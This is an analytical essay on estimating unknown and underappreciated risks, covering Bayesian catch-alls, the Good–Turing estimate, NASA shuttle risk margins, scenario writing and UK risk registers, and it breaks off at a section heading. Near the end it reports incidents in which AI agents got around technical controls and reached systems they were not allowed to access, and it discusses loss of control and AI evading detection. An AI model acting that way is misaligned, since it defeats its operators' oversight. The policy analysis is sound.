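A sensible inspector would wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she had listed that possibility at the start and given it a prior of only 1 in 1,000, the five results would have raised its probability to 86%.

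In 1970 the American physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if all the stated hypotheses are false. The catch-all covers explanations nobody has thought of, but Bayes' theorem also needs its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. A positive test is to be expected if the strips are contaminated, but there is no clear way to say how probable it is if "something else is going on". Shimony recommended giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, and leave its likelihood open too.

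Suppose investigators of an explosion assign a probability of 45% to a gas leak, 45% to an electrical fault and 10% to a cause they have not thought of. They then find a residue that 1% of gas leaks and 0.1% of electrical faults leave behind. The residue favours a leak over an electrical fault by 10 to 1, whatever the unlisted causes may be. But the probability of an unlisted cause now depends on how often such causes leave this residue, which nobody can say. If they leave it 0.1% of the time, that probability falls from 10% to 2%. If they leave it half the time, it rises to 91%.

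Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore offer two ways to state the result. The investigators can carry the unknown quantities through the calculation as symbols, or they can state every probability on the condition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. With both methods they can still compare the leak with the electrical fault, but they can't give an overall probability for either cause. The comparison is often enough for a scientist choosing between theories. A regulator deciding whether a plant is safe enough needs the overall probability, and so has to assign a probability to the catch-all, even if the grounds for it are weak.

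The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that the allowance for unconceived possibilities should often be large. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, and their successors have then replaced it with one that nobody had conceived of at the time. Stanford calls these later theories "unconceived alternatives". Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth fits the pattern, since he could not have considered radioactive heat. It is less clear how far the argument extends to engineering. Old theories of heredity or heat dealt with things that nobody could observe directly, but the designers of a new pump know a good deal about how pumps fail. The argument has more force for a technology whose inner workings its own developers don't understand.

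### When a new possibility turns up

When somebody thinks of a new hazard, the analyst has to give it some probability. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed taking that probability from the old possibilities in proportion to what each already had, so the ratios among them stay fixed. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes possibilities and shares their probability proportionally among those that remain. Their main justification is that discovering an unrelated third possibility should not reverse someone's preference between bets on two old ones.

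Suppose engineers think a plant's next shutdown will come from a pump with probability 60% or a valve with probability 40%. A colleague points out that the control software could also cause a shutdown, and they give this a probability of 20%. The probability for the pump then drops to 48% and for the valve to 32%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

If the engineers had kept a catch-all, they could have taken the new hazard's probability from that instead. They might have started with 45% for the pump, 30% for the valve and 25% for anything else. They could then have given the software 20 of those 25 points, leaving 5 in reserve and the pump and valve unchanged. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" from the catch-all. He objected that it leaves later discoveries to share ever smaller amounts of probability, and that it describes scientific revolutions poorly. Wenmackers and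 Romeijn avoid the shrinking reserve by never giving the catch-all a definite probability. Like Karni and Vierø, they keep the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working, and he suspects an affair. Someone then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although he had already considered both of those possibilities.

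The same thing can happen in the plant. Suppose the engineers realise that a cleaning fluid they have used for years could be eating away the pump seals. They already knew about the fluid's use and have only now seen that it might matter. If this doubles their estimate of how often the pump fails, the ratio of pump to valve goes from 3:2 to 3:1, and the probabilities become 75% for the pump and 25% for the valve.

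Changing the ratio would be reasonable even if these people had thought of the party or the seals unprompted. A defender of fixed ratios therefore can't explain the change just by saying that they received new information, namely somebody's suggestion or a fact about chemistry. Keeping the ratios fixed is a sensible default when the new hazard is a separate alternative to the old ones. It fails when the new possibility is one way an old hazard could arise, or when it changes how well an old hypothesis explains the evidence. Valenzuela-Stookey has loosened Karni and Vierø's model in another way, so that a discovery can also rule out something that had seemed possible.

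None of these rules determines whether the engineers should give the software 20% or 2%. They also apply only after the discovery, so the engineers can't use them to decide beforehand how much probability to reserve for unknown hazards.

### The fault tree with missing branches

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether experienced people notice a large gap in a list, using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. The psychologists asked people to estimate what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. They should have assigned the failures from those missing branches to "all other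 problems".

People who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39% to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given about 46.8% to "all other problems", but gave it 14%. A second group, whose tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, should have given it 61.1% but gave 22.7%. The first group assigned only about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the second a little over a quarter, and both spread the rest over the other branches they could see.

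Experienced car mechanics also failed to allow for the missing branches. In a related experiment, people attributed more of the failures to a part of the car when the psychologists split its branch into two.

Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some of the effect comes from ambiguous labels. A person who sees no branch for the ignition may reasonably file a bad spark plug under "other engine problems" without having forgotten it. This weakens the result somewhat, but people are unlikely to have filed vandalism under the battery. If people miss half the causes of a car problem that most drivers have met, a panel's feeling that its list of hazards for a new technology is complete must be weak evidence that it is. Reviewers are almost as likely to accept an incomplete list as a complete one, so the likelihood ratio for their approval is close to 1.

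### Counting the causes seen only once

Where there is a log of past incidents, it contains better evidence about what is missing. Suppose a plant has recorded 200 incidents, and 20 of the causes in the log appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will have a cause not yet in the log is

20 / 200 = 10%.

The British statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking.

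To see why it works, we can treat each of the 200 incidents in turn as if it had happened last. Its cause would then have been new only if none of the other 199 incidents shared it, which is true of exactly 20 incidents. So one in ten of these "last" incidents would have had a new cause.

The algebra is short. If cause i is responsible for a share pᵢ of incidents, the probability that it is absent from the first n − 1 incidents and then produces the next one is

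pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose each incident independently has cause i with probability pᵢ. The probability that incident n is the first with cause i is then pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and summing this over all causes, known and unknown, gives the probability that incident n has a new cause. The probability that cause i appears exactly once among n incidents is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because its single appearance could come at any of n places. The expected number of causes that appear exactly once is therefore n times the probability that incident n has a new cause. We can estimate that probability, without knowing how many causes exist, by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by n. This estimate is right on average for incident n, and for a long log the probability for the next incident is almost the same.

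The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the share from each cause stays constant. A repair, a new supplier or a cold winter can break that assumption. Staff must also include odd incidents in their reports and sort all incidents consistently. If one engineer writes "pump failure" and another writes "worn seal on pump 3", the second engineer's log will contain more one-off causes and produce a higher estimate. Because 20 is a small number, chance alone could easily move it by four or five, which would shift the estimate by more than two percentage points.

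The method fails when the log contains very few incidents. If five incidents have five different causes, it gives an estimate of 100% only because no cause has appeared twice.

The estimate does not measure severity, which is its most serious limit for catastrophes. If the plant has 20 incidents a year, about two should come from new causes, but those could be minor leaks or include an explosion. Estimating the probability of a disaster from a new cause also requires knowing what share of new causes are disastrous, and a log without disasters contains little evidence about that.

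Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, adapt the idea to machine learning. They replace causes with the situations in which a system has to work, such as a person wearing a motion sensor on the left wrist while climbing stairs. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. If that number is one, blind-spot mass is the quantity that Good and Turing estimated. A higher number also includes situations that appear too rarely in the data for the system to handle reliably. The system's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar situations, weighted by how common each is. A system that is right 99% of the time in familiar situations and 50% of the time in the rest would be right about 94% of the time overall if a tenth of its work were unfamiliar.

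Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples, both for motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They used each situation's observed share of the data as its probability, which gives situations that never appeared a probability of zero. So the 95% describes how thinly the existing data cover the listed situations and is not a Good–Turing estimate of what is missing. It also depends on how finely someone divides the situations. On one public dataset, dividing the same data further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement turned 14 situations into 78 and increased the blind-spot mass.

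They also define a version that weights each situation by the harm a mistake would cause, so a fall counts for more than a walk. This accounts for the severity of situations on the list, but gives no weight to a situation that nobody has described.

### What NASA believed about the shuttle

The space shuttle is a rare case in which analysts can compare early estimates with a later reconstruction of the risk. Its managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 reflected NASA's experience with risk analysis during the Apollo programme. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA analysis had put Apollo's chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped the work, fearing that such numbers would do "irreparable harm". Apollo then succeeded, which seemed to confirm that careful design mattered rather than statistics.

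NASA could not avoid risk analysis altogether, because the shuttle was to launch the Galileo space probe, which carried plutonium. The first study found that solid-fuel rocket boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. Jones recounts that NASA set this record aside and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". An Air Force review found no quantitative justification for the change. NASA's Johnson Space Center later estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of the kind of booster failure that would destroy Challenger.

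In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Challenger accident report, Feynman pointed out that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The working engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 for the whole shuttle was therefore, if anything, optimistic.

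He also explained how NASA had come to underrate a hazard it knew about. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials reasoned that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers had not meant the beam to crack at all, so the crack is evidence that they misunderstood something, not that the beam has two-thirds of its strength to spare.

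Feynman roughly estimated the risk from unknown faults in the space shuttle's main engines, based on how often new faults had been turning up. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers appeared to have solved many of these problems, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the risk from unknown faults was 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He then added the risk from known faults that nobody had yet fixed. NASA's management claimed a failure risk of 1 in 100,000 for the engines.

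Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA re-estimated the risk of its flights using what it had learned in thirty years. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarises the results reported in the newspaper *Florida Today*. The chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, which included Challenger's last, and 1 in 90 by 2011. The shuttle programme's manager said there had been no way to know this at the time.

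If those figures are right, NASA was lucky before Challenger, because the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 7%. The flight record up to and including the accident is about as probable under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under the higher figures. The case for the higher figures therefore depends on what NASA later learned about the O-rings, the foam and other weak points.

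The risk did not fall steadily either. Benjamin and colleagues, who worked from the same reconstruction, report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later NASA stopped using Freon when it applied foam to the external tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. The change was meant as an improvement, but it had created a new hazard or at least enlarged an old one.

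### A margin for unknown and underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues used the reconstruction to estimate how much risk a good analysis would have missed. They took NASA's final model of the shuttle and removed the lessons of the two accidents, which gave the risk that a detailed PRA could have found before each flight. Before Challenger's last launch, a detailed PRA would have given a risk of about 1 in 50, when the actual risk was 1 in 10.

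Better use of existing evidence could have raised NASA's estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, a factor of 2,000. Only the remaining factor of five in NASA's error came from risks that such an analysis would have missed or underrated.

Other rockets gave similar factors. Across 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, built in great haste, began with about ten times the risk from known causes. The factor was about three for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket began with almost no excess risk, because its designers started from the older Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Engineers in each programme fixed the cause of every accident, and the total risk halved roughly every 40 flights.

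Benjamin and colleagues drew up guidelines for a new system from these cases. The analyst calculates the known risk, then adds a multiple of that risk as a margin.

| Added margin | Conditions | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 125 flights or operating cycles, and a risk that has levelled off | Mature rockets and the later shuttle |
| About 1 × known risk | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, familiar technology | Early Delta flights |
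| About 2 × | New technology under real time pressure, but with safety first and open management; or moderate time pressure with safety no higher than cost and schedule | Early Atlas flights; the early shuttle as it might have been with later reforms |
| About 4 × | New technology, real time pressure, safety no higher than cost or schedule, hierarchical management | Early shuttle flights |
| Up to 9 × | Extreme time pressure, safety well below cost or schedule, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Early Soyuz and Molniya flights |

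Designs in which a fault in one part quickly spreads to others also belong in the higher rows. An added margin of 4 means the total risk is five times the known risk. With that margin, if NASA will tolerate at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, the known risk must be no more than 1 in 500.

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes how the margin would change over a programme's life. It starts at a size based on the history of similar systems and shrinks as flights go by. When a flight reveals a new hazard, analysts add it to the known risk, and if the total is then too high, engineers must reduce it. The margin can also be smaller from the start if, before the first flight, the programme deals with the conditions that produce surprises.

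Project managers have long set aside money for problems they can't foresee. Benjamin and colleagues note that, after adjusting for inflation, the shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate and the Hubble telescope 3.3 times. NASA's projects routinely include reserves for cost and weight, but its safety rules had not required a reserve for the probability of killing the crew.

Benjamin and colleagues argue that the margin should be a multiple of the known risk, rather than a fixed amount, because many safety measures work against known and unknown hazards alike. After the Columbia accident, astronauts inspected the shuttle's surface in orbit for damage from foam, and the same inspection could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But they accept that a narrow repair to one component offers no such protection. Using a multiple also means that an analyst who leaves out half of the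 known hazards will halve the margin, when it should be larger. The guidelines therefore apply only to a full PRA whose results are in line with experience of similar systems.

The evidence behind the multiples is limited. Most of it comes from rockets, and Benjamin and colleagues say that other ways of estimating the early failure rates gave noticeably higher or lower results. They also already knew how each programme had turned out when they judged how hurried or hierarchical it was. For reactors, they suggest a total of 4 to 10 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, but that range is based on only three accidents. I would not rely on the difference between 2 and 4. There is better support for the general finding that a careful analysis of a new and complex system tends to give an estimate several times too low, because the same pattern appears in rockets, reactors and military equipment.

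### Technologies without an accident history

These multiples are hard to apply to a technology that has never had a major accident, such as advanced AI. Advanced AI seems to meet most of the conditions in the bottom rows of the table, because the technology is new, competition is strong and the systems are poorly understood. But the multiples are meant for a full PRA, and multiplying a partial estimate by ten would not make it an estimate of the total risk. Nobody has produced a full PRA of advanced AI, and there is no similar system with a long record to check one against.

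Multiplying by ten also fails for large probabilities, since ten times 20% is 200%. An analyst could multiply the odds instead, which would turn 20% into about 71%, but none of NASA's data concern risks of that kind. People who give a figure such as 20% for an AI catastrophe have usually made some allowance for surprises already, so adding a margin would count surprises twice.

The sample is also selective, because Benjamin and colleagues studied technologies with enough accidents to measure. Including cases such as the early fears about colliders and about igniting the atmosphere, which came to nothing, would lower the average multiple. But rockets became safer because engineers could examine each wreck and try again. If the first accident could leave no chance to try again, engineers may not be able to learn this way, and the margin would not shrink after 40 trials.

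The list of conditions probably applies to other fields better than the numbers do. Haste, unfamiliar technology and managers who don't hear bad news are plausible reasons for missing hazards in any field. A regulator can use them to judge which of two developers needs the larger margin, but not how large it should be.

### Writing the missing scenarios

Analysts can try to discover some unknown hazards as well as allow for them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this for AI in repeated rounds. In each round, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has not happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates the catastrophe's probability over a given period and the losses it would cause. An agency combines these estimates with those for events that have happened, publishes the result and commissions the next story.

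The model for this is an exercise that the US government already runs with insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers must work out what they would owe for damaged buildings, lost business and injured workers. No such attack has taken place, but the detail lets each company check the scenario against its own policies.

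Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. If underwriters give one scenario an annual rate of 1 in 200 and a loss of $10 billion, and another a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $200 billion, the two add $50 million and $200 million to the expected annual loss, amounts that an analyst who looks only at past events would leave out.

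Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to prevent a gripping story from being judged more probable than it is. Carpenter and colleagues let the underwriters decide that a horrifying scenario is almost impossible, so the process can calm fears as well as raise them. The separation is sensible because extra detail makes a story more convincing, even though it can only lower the story's probability. A bomb on a given corner on a given Tuesday is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in America that year. The underwriters would have to estimate the probability of the whole family of scenarios each story belongs to, without counting the same attack under two stories.

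The mathematical part of the proposal is less persuasive than the practical part. Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate losses compared with one who does, but they assume that the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overrate dramatic events, each round could make the estimate worse, and there is no catastrophe to check it against. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the full procedure.

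Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar disasters. Real catastrophes can trigger one another, as when a power failure disrupts transport and then the financial markets, but the basic model treats them as independent. Criminals could learn from published scenarios. An AI system evading detection might also choose a course of action that nobody had written about, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private, although fewer people could then find mistakes in them.

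The estimate will leave out any catastrophe nobody has imagined, however many rounds the agency runs, and a long list of scenarios could make people overconfident that the list is complete. The agency could roughly gauge how much the teams have left to find by counting the mechanisms that appear in only one story. If several teams worked separately and nearly every mechanism turned up more than once, another round would probably add little, but if half the stories had a mechanism that appeared nowhere else, there would be plenty left to find. This would estimate only what such teams can imagine, though, and they could all share a blind spot.

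## Known and unknown risks in risk registers

Governments and large companies usually list hazards in a risk register, which they review every few months or years. The register makes somebody responsible for each hazard. It also shapes what an organisation pays for, so a hazard missing from it may get no money or planning until it causes harm.

### What an entry contains

Each entry in a risk register describes one risk, names an owner who has to manage it, and scores its likelihood and impact, usually from 1 to 5. Most entries also list the safeguards in place and the owner's next step. A risk matrix plots all the entries on a grid of likelihood against impact, often coloured from green to red.

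A score's meaning depends on the register. A likelihood of 3 means "more likely than not" in the *Corporate Risk Register* (2026) of Ireland's Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, but a 1 to 5% chance in the UK's national register. Organisations also list only the risks within their own remit. NHS England's *Risk management* explains that its registers focus on risks to the organisation itself. Its strategic register therefore includes cyber attacks but not a pandemic, although the government rates a pandemic as a high national risk.

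Suppose a water company installs a new type of filter membrane that has been on the market for only three years. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A membrane tears and lets bacteria into the water supply |
| Owner | Head of water treatment |
| Likelihood | 3 (1–5% within five years), with little data behind it |
| Impact | 4 |
| Safeguards | Chlorine; daily tests for bacteria |
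| Next step | Age ten membranes artificially, test them by June, then revise the score |

The tear is a known unknown. Nobody knows how often these membranes fail, but the company is aware of the gap and can pay for a test to find out.

Suppose the glue in the membrane slowly releases a poison that the daily tests don't detect, and nobody at the company or the manufacturer has thought of this. The company can't write an entry for it, and once an engineer could write one, the poison would be a known unknown. The company could add a row for "unforeseen membrane problems", which would work like a catch-all hypothesis. But the owner of that row would not know what to test or repair, and its likelihood score would be a guess. The row's main use would be to justify holding something in reserve.

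An underappreciated risk has an entry in the risk register, but its score is far too low. The entry can make matters worse, because managers who see an owner, a safeguard and a green rating may assume that somebody has dealt with the risk.

### Reserves for listed and unlisted risks

Project managers commonly keep a contingency reserve for the risks they have identified and a management reserve for those they have not. Suppose the water company is building a treatment plant. Its register lists a 20% chance that bad ground will add £500,000 to the cost and a 50% chance that a late delivery will add £60,000. The expected costs are £100,000 and £30,000, so the company might set a contingency reserve of £130,000.

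A reserve based on the expected cost of bad ground would not cover the full cost if bad ground occurred. Such a reserve works for a company with many projects, because money left over from one can cover a loss on another. A company with a single project needs a larger reserve or insurance, and a country facing a catastrophe is more like that company.

The management reserve covers risks that nobody has listed, so companies often set it as a percentage of the budget, and senior managers decide when to release it. Past projects can provide the percentage. If the company's earlier plants cost an average of 8% more than planned because of events that were in no register, 8% is a reasonable starting point. NASA's proposed safety margins apply the same idea to the probability of losing a crew.

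For a national catastrophe, the reserve has to consist mostly of things that would be useful whatever the cause. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes planning for the consequences that many risks share, and gives national stockpiles and expert response teams as examples of general capabilities. A cyber attack, a storm and an engineering fault could each cut off a hospital's electricity, and the same generator would help each time. Spare hospital beds and radios that work without the phone network would also count. A stockpile of a drug that works against only one disease is a contingency reserve.

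Such a reserve helps only if enough people survive to use it and the damage can be repaired. If the catastrophe would be permanent, a government has to build in its margin beforehand by accepting less known risk.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a longer internal assessment. It came out in July 2026 and contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios.

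According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials identified risks for the 2023 edition by consulting experts in government, partner agencies, universities and industry. A department or other public body owns each risk and assesses its likelihood and impact. For the 2026 edition, panels that included outside experts reviewed the assessments, partly to guard against groupthink.

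The owner assesses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to guidance for officials, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, this rule is meant to stop the government from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The guidance also tells owners to base the scenario on information such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent, which is harder to do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

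Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The scores are 1 for a chance below 0.2%, 2 for 0.2–1%, 3 for 1–5%, 4 for 5–25% and 5 for above 25%. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because those threats can change faster. Two risks with the same likelihood score can therefore have different annual probabilities. If the rate is constant, a score of 4 means about 1 to 6% a year for a flood and about 2.5 to 13% a year for a cyber attack.

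Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Failure of the water supply was an underappreciated risk, as defined here, until 2026, when officials raised its impact score to 5 after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

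The method leaves out several kinds of risk. The government does not publish some highly sensitive ones. It assesses slow-moving risks separately, and it can't list hazards that none of its experts have thought of. It also discards the extreme outcomes of the hazards it does list, though these can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million. If the owner excludes the second possibility as too unlikely, the register covers 100 expected deaths and omits 1,000.

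The pandemic entry shows that a register can include a risk that is partly unknown. It covers "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic disease that nobody has yet identified. The hazard is a known unknown because we know that new diseases appear and spread, but not which pathogen will cause this one. Planners had to assume some details, such as that up to half the population would fall ill.

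### Preparing for influenza and getting a coronavirus

Before 2020, the UK's pandemic plans centred on influenza. The 2017 edition of the register estimated that an influenza pandemic could cause up to 750,000 deaths. It had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, including coronaviruses, with an estimate of up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that it would be impossible to stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Planning therefore concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead, and the country stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, which don't work against a coronavirus. It had far too little capacity for mass testing and contact tracing. South Korea had built up that capacity after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015.

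Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She criticised the reliance on a single influenza scenario and the lack of attention to preventing a disease from spreading. She also found that the 2011 strategy was outdated and inflexible, and that the government virtually abandoned it once the pandemic began. She recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

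Planning for only the most likely scenario can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the next pandemic has a 60% chance of being influenza and a 40% chance of being a coronavirus, and that the two would be equally deadly. For the same money, a government can buy antivirals, which would prevent 40% of deaths from influenza and none from a coronavirus, or contact tracing, which would prevent 25% of deaths from either. A planner who considers only influenza will buy the antivirals. But on average they would prevent 24% of deaths, slightly less than contact tracing, and there is a 40% chance they would prevent none.

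Planning for a single severe scenario has some merit, because no government can write a separate plan for every possible germ, and the capacity it builds can be useful in other scenarios. For example, emergency legislation that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the assumptions about how the disease would spread were wrong, and a more severe influenza scenario would not have corrected them.

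The 2026 guide treats the next pathogen as unknown and notes that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than 50%, but it still describes one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Planners can vary the number of patients to estimate how many hospital beds the country might need. To choose between antivirals, border checks and contact tracing, they also have to vary how the disease spreads and whether people can pass it on before they feel ill.

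### What a risk matrix can get wrong

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made the best-known criticism of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%, and that it sometimes rates the smaller risk higher.

Take the UK's likelihood bands, and suppose that an impact of 4 covers anything from 200 to 1,000 deaths.

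| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | 6% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 12.6 |
| Chemical fire | 4.8% | 950 | 3 | 4 | 45.6 |

The matrix ranks the dam above the fire, even though the fire's expected death toll is more than three times as high. This happens because the dam's 6% probability falls in a higher band than the fire's 4.8%, while the dam's 210 deaths and the fire's 950 fall in the same band.

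Matrices do worst when the more likely risks are also the less harmful ones, which is common. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with values of 0.35 and 0.40 gets the lowest rating because both are below 0.5, although their product is 0.14. A risk with values of 0.15 and 0.60 gets a medium rating, although their product is only 0.09. The matrix reverses the order of every pair of risks that it rates differently, so a coin toss would rank those pairs better.

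The broad categories at the ends of the scales are a bigger problem for the catastrophes considered here. The highest impact score in the UK's register is 5, so a disaster that kills several thousand people could get the same score as one that kills most of the population. The lowest likelihood band includes both a 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. A matrix with these scales can't show whether a safety measure has made an extreme risk a thousand times smaller.

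People who use risk matrices mostly defend them as a way to communicate. A hospital manager or a mayor can see at a glance which risks need discussion, and people arguing over whether a risk scores 2 or 4 often discover that two departments have different facts. The numbers behind the scores are also rough. If the chance of a dam failure could be anywhere from 2 to 15%, it seems fussy to complain about a ranking that is wrong by a factor of three.

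This is a fair defence of the matrix as a picture, but when numbers are rough there is reason to show their ranges, which a dot in a square hides. A matrix also omits information that a government needs before it spends money, such as how much it would cost to reduce each risk and how far the risk would fall. Replacing a £50 valve may be more worthwhile than spending millions on the risk in the reddest square. The matrix is therefore a poor basis for a budget, though it is reasonably safe to use as an index to the estimates behind it.

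### Where AI stands in the UK's registers

The UK divides national risks into acute ones, which arrive suddenly and need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do their damage over years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including AI. That classification suits gradual effects, such as changes to people's jobs. It is less suitable for loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators can't stop them, because that could happen within hours.

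In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss of control. Jarvis did not say whether the next national register would include it too.

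The July 2026 edition added seven risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), they include interference in elections and other democratic processes, a failure of digital systems, and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The accompanying guide still classes AI as a chronic risk that can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Owners of acute risks must now explain how AI and other chronic risks could make theirs worse, so the water entry should cover criminals using AI to attack the water supply. But an AI system that escapes control without an attacker doesn't fit easily under any of the new headings that the government has named, and the guide does not mention loss of control.

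In *Artificial intelligence update*, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. During development or testing, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely unsupervised) had got around technical controls and reached real systems they were not supposed to access. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Narayan thought that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The minister also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government team for responding to incidents involving AI agents.

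In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using a cyber security bill to protect essential services from loss of control, and would look at how companies could report near misses. The owner of a register entry could use those reports to estimate the likelihood of loss of control, much as the NRC uses near misses at reactors.

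A risk register can include loss of control over AI before anyone agrees on how likely it is. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical routes to loss of control but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain, which makes it a typical known unknown. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, a commentary in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, put the chance at 10–20% within five years. That would score 4 on the UK's likelihood scale, the same as a pandemic. An official who thought the estimate was ten times too high would score the risk 3. The entry could record both scores and the reasons for them.

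Choosing the scenario would be harder than choosing the score. The worst outcome of losing control of AI is human extinction, which an owner might well exclude as highly unlikely. The entry would then describe something like a week of disrupted networks, and the government would prepare for that. This would repeat the influenza mistake, because measures that help with a week of disruption may be useless against a system that people can't switch off.

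A risk register entry also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The first was that nobody had defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds.

### AI developers' frameworks as registers

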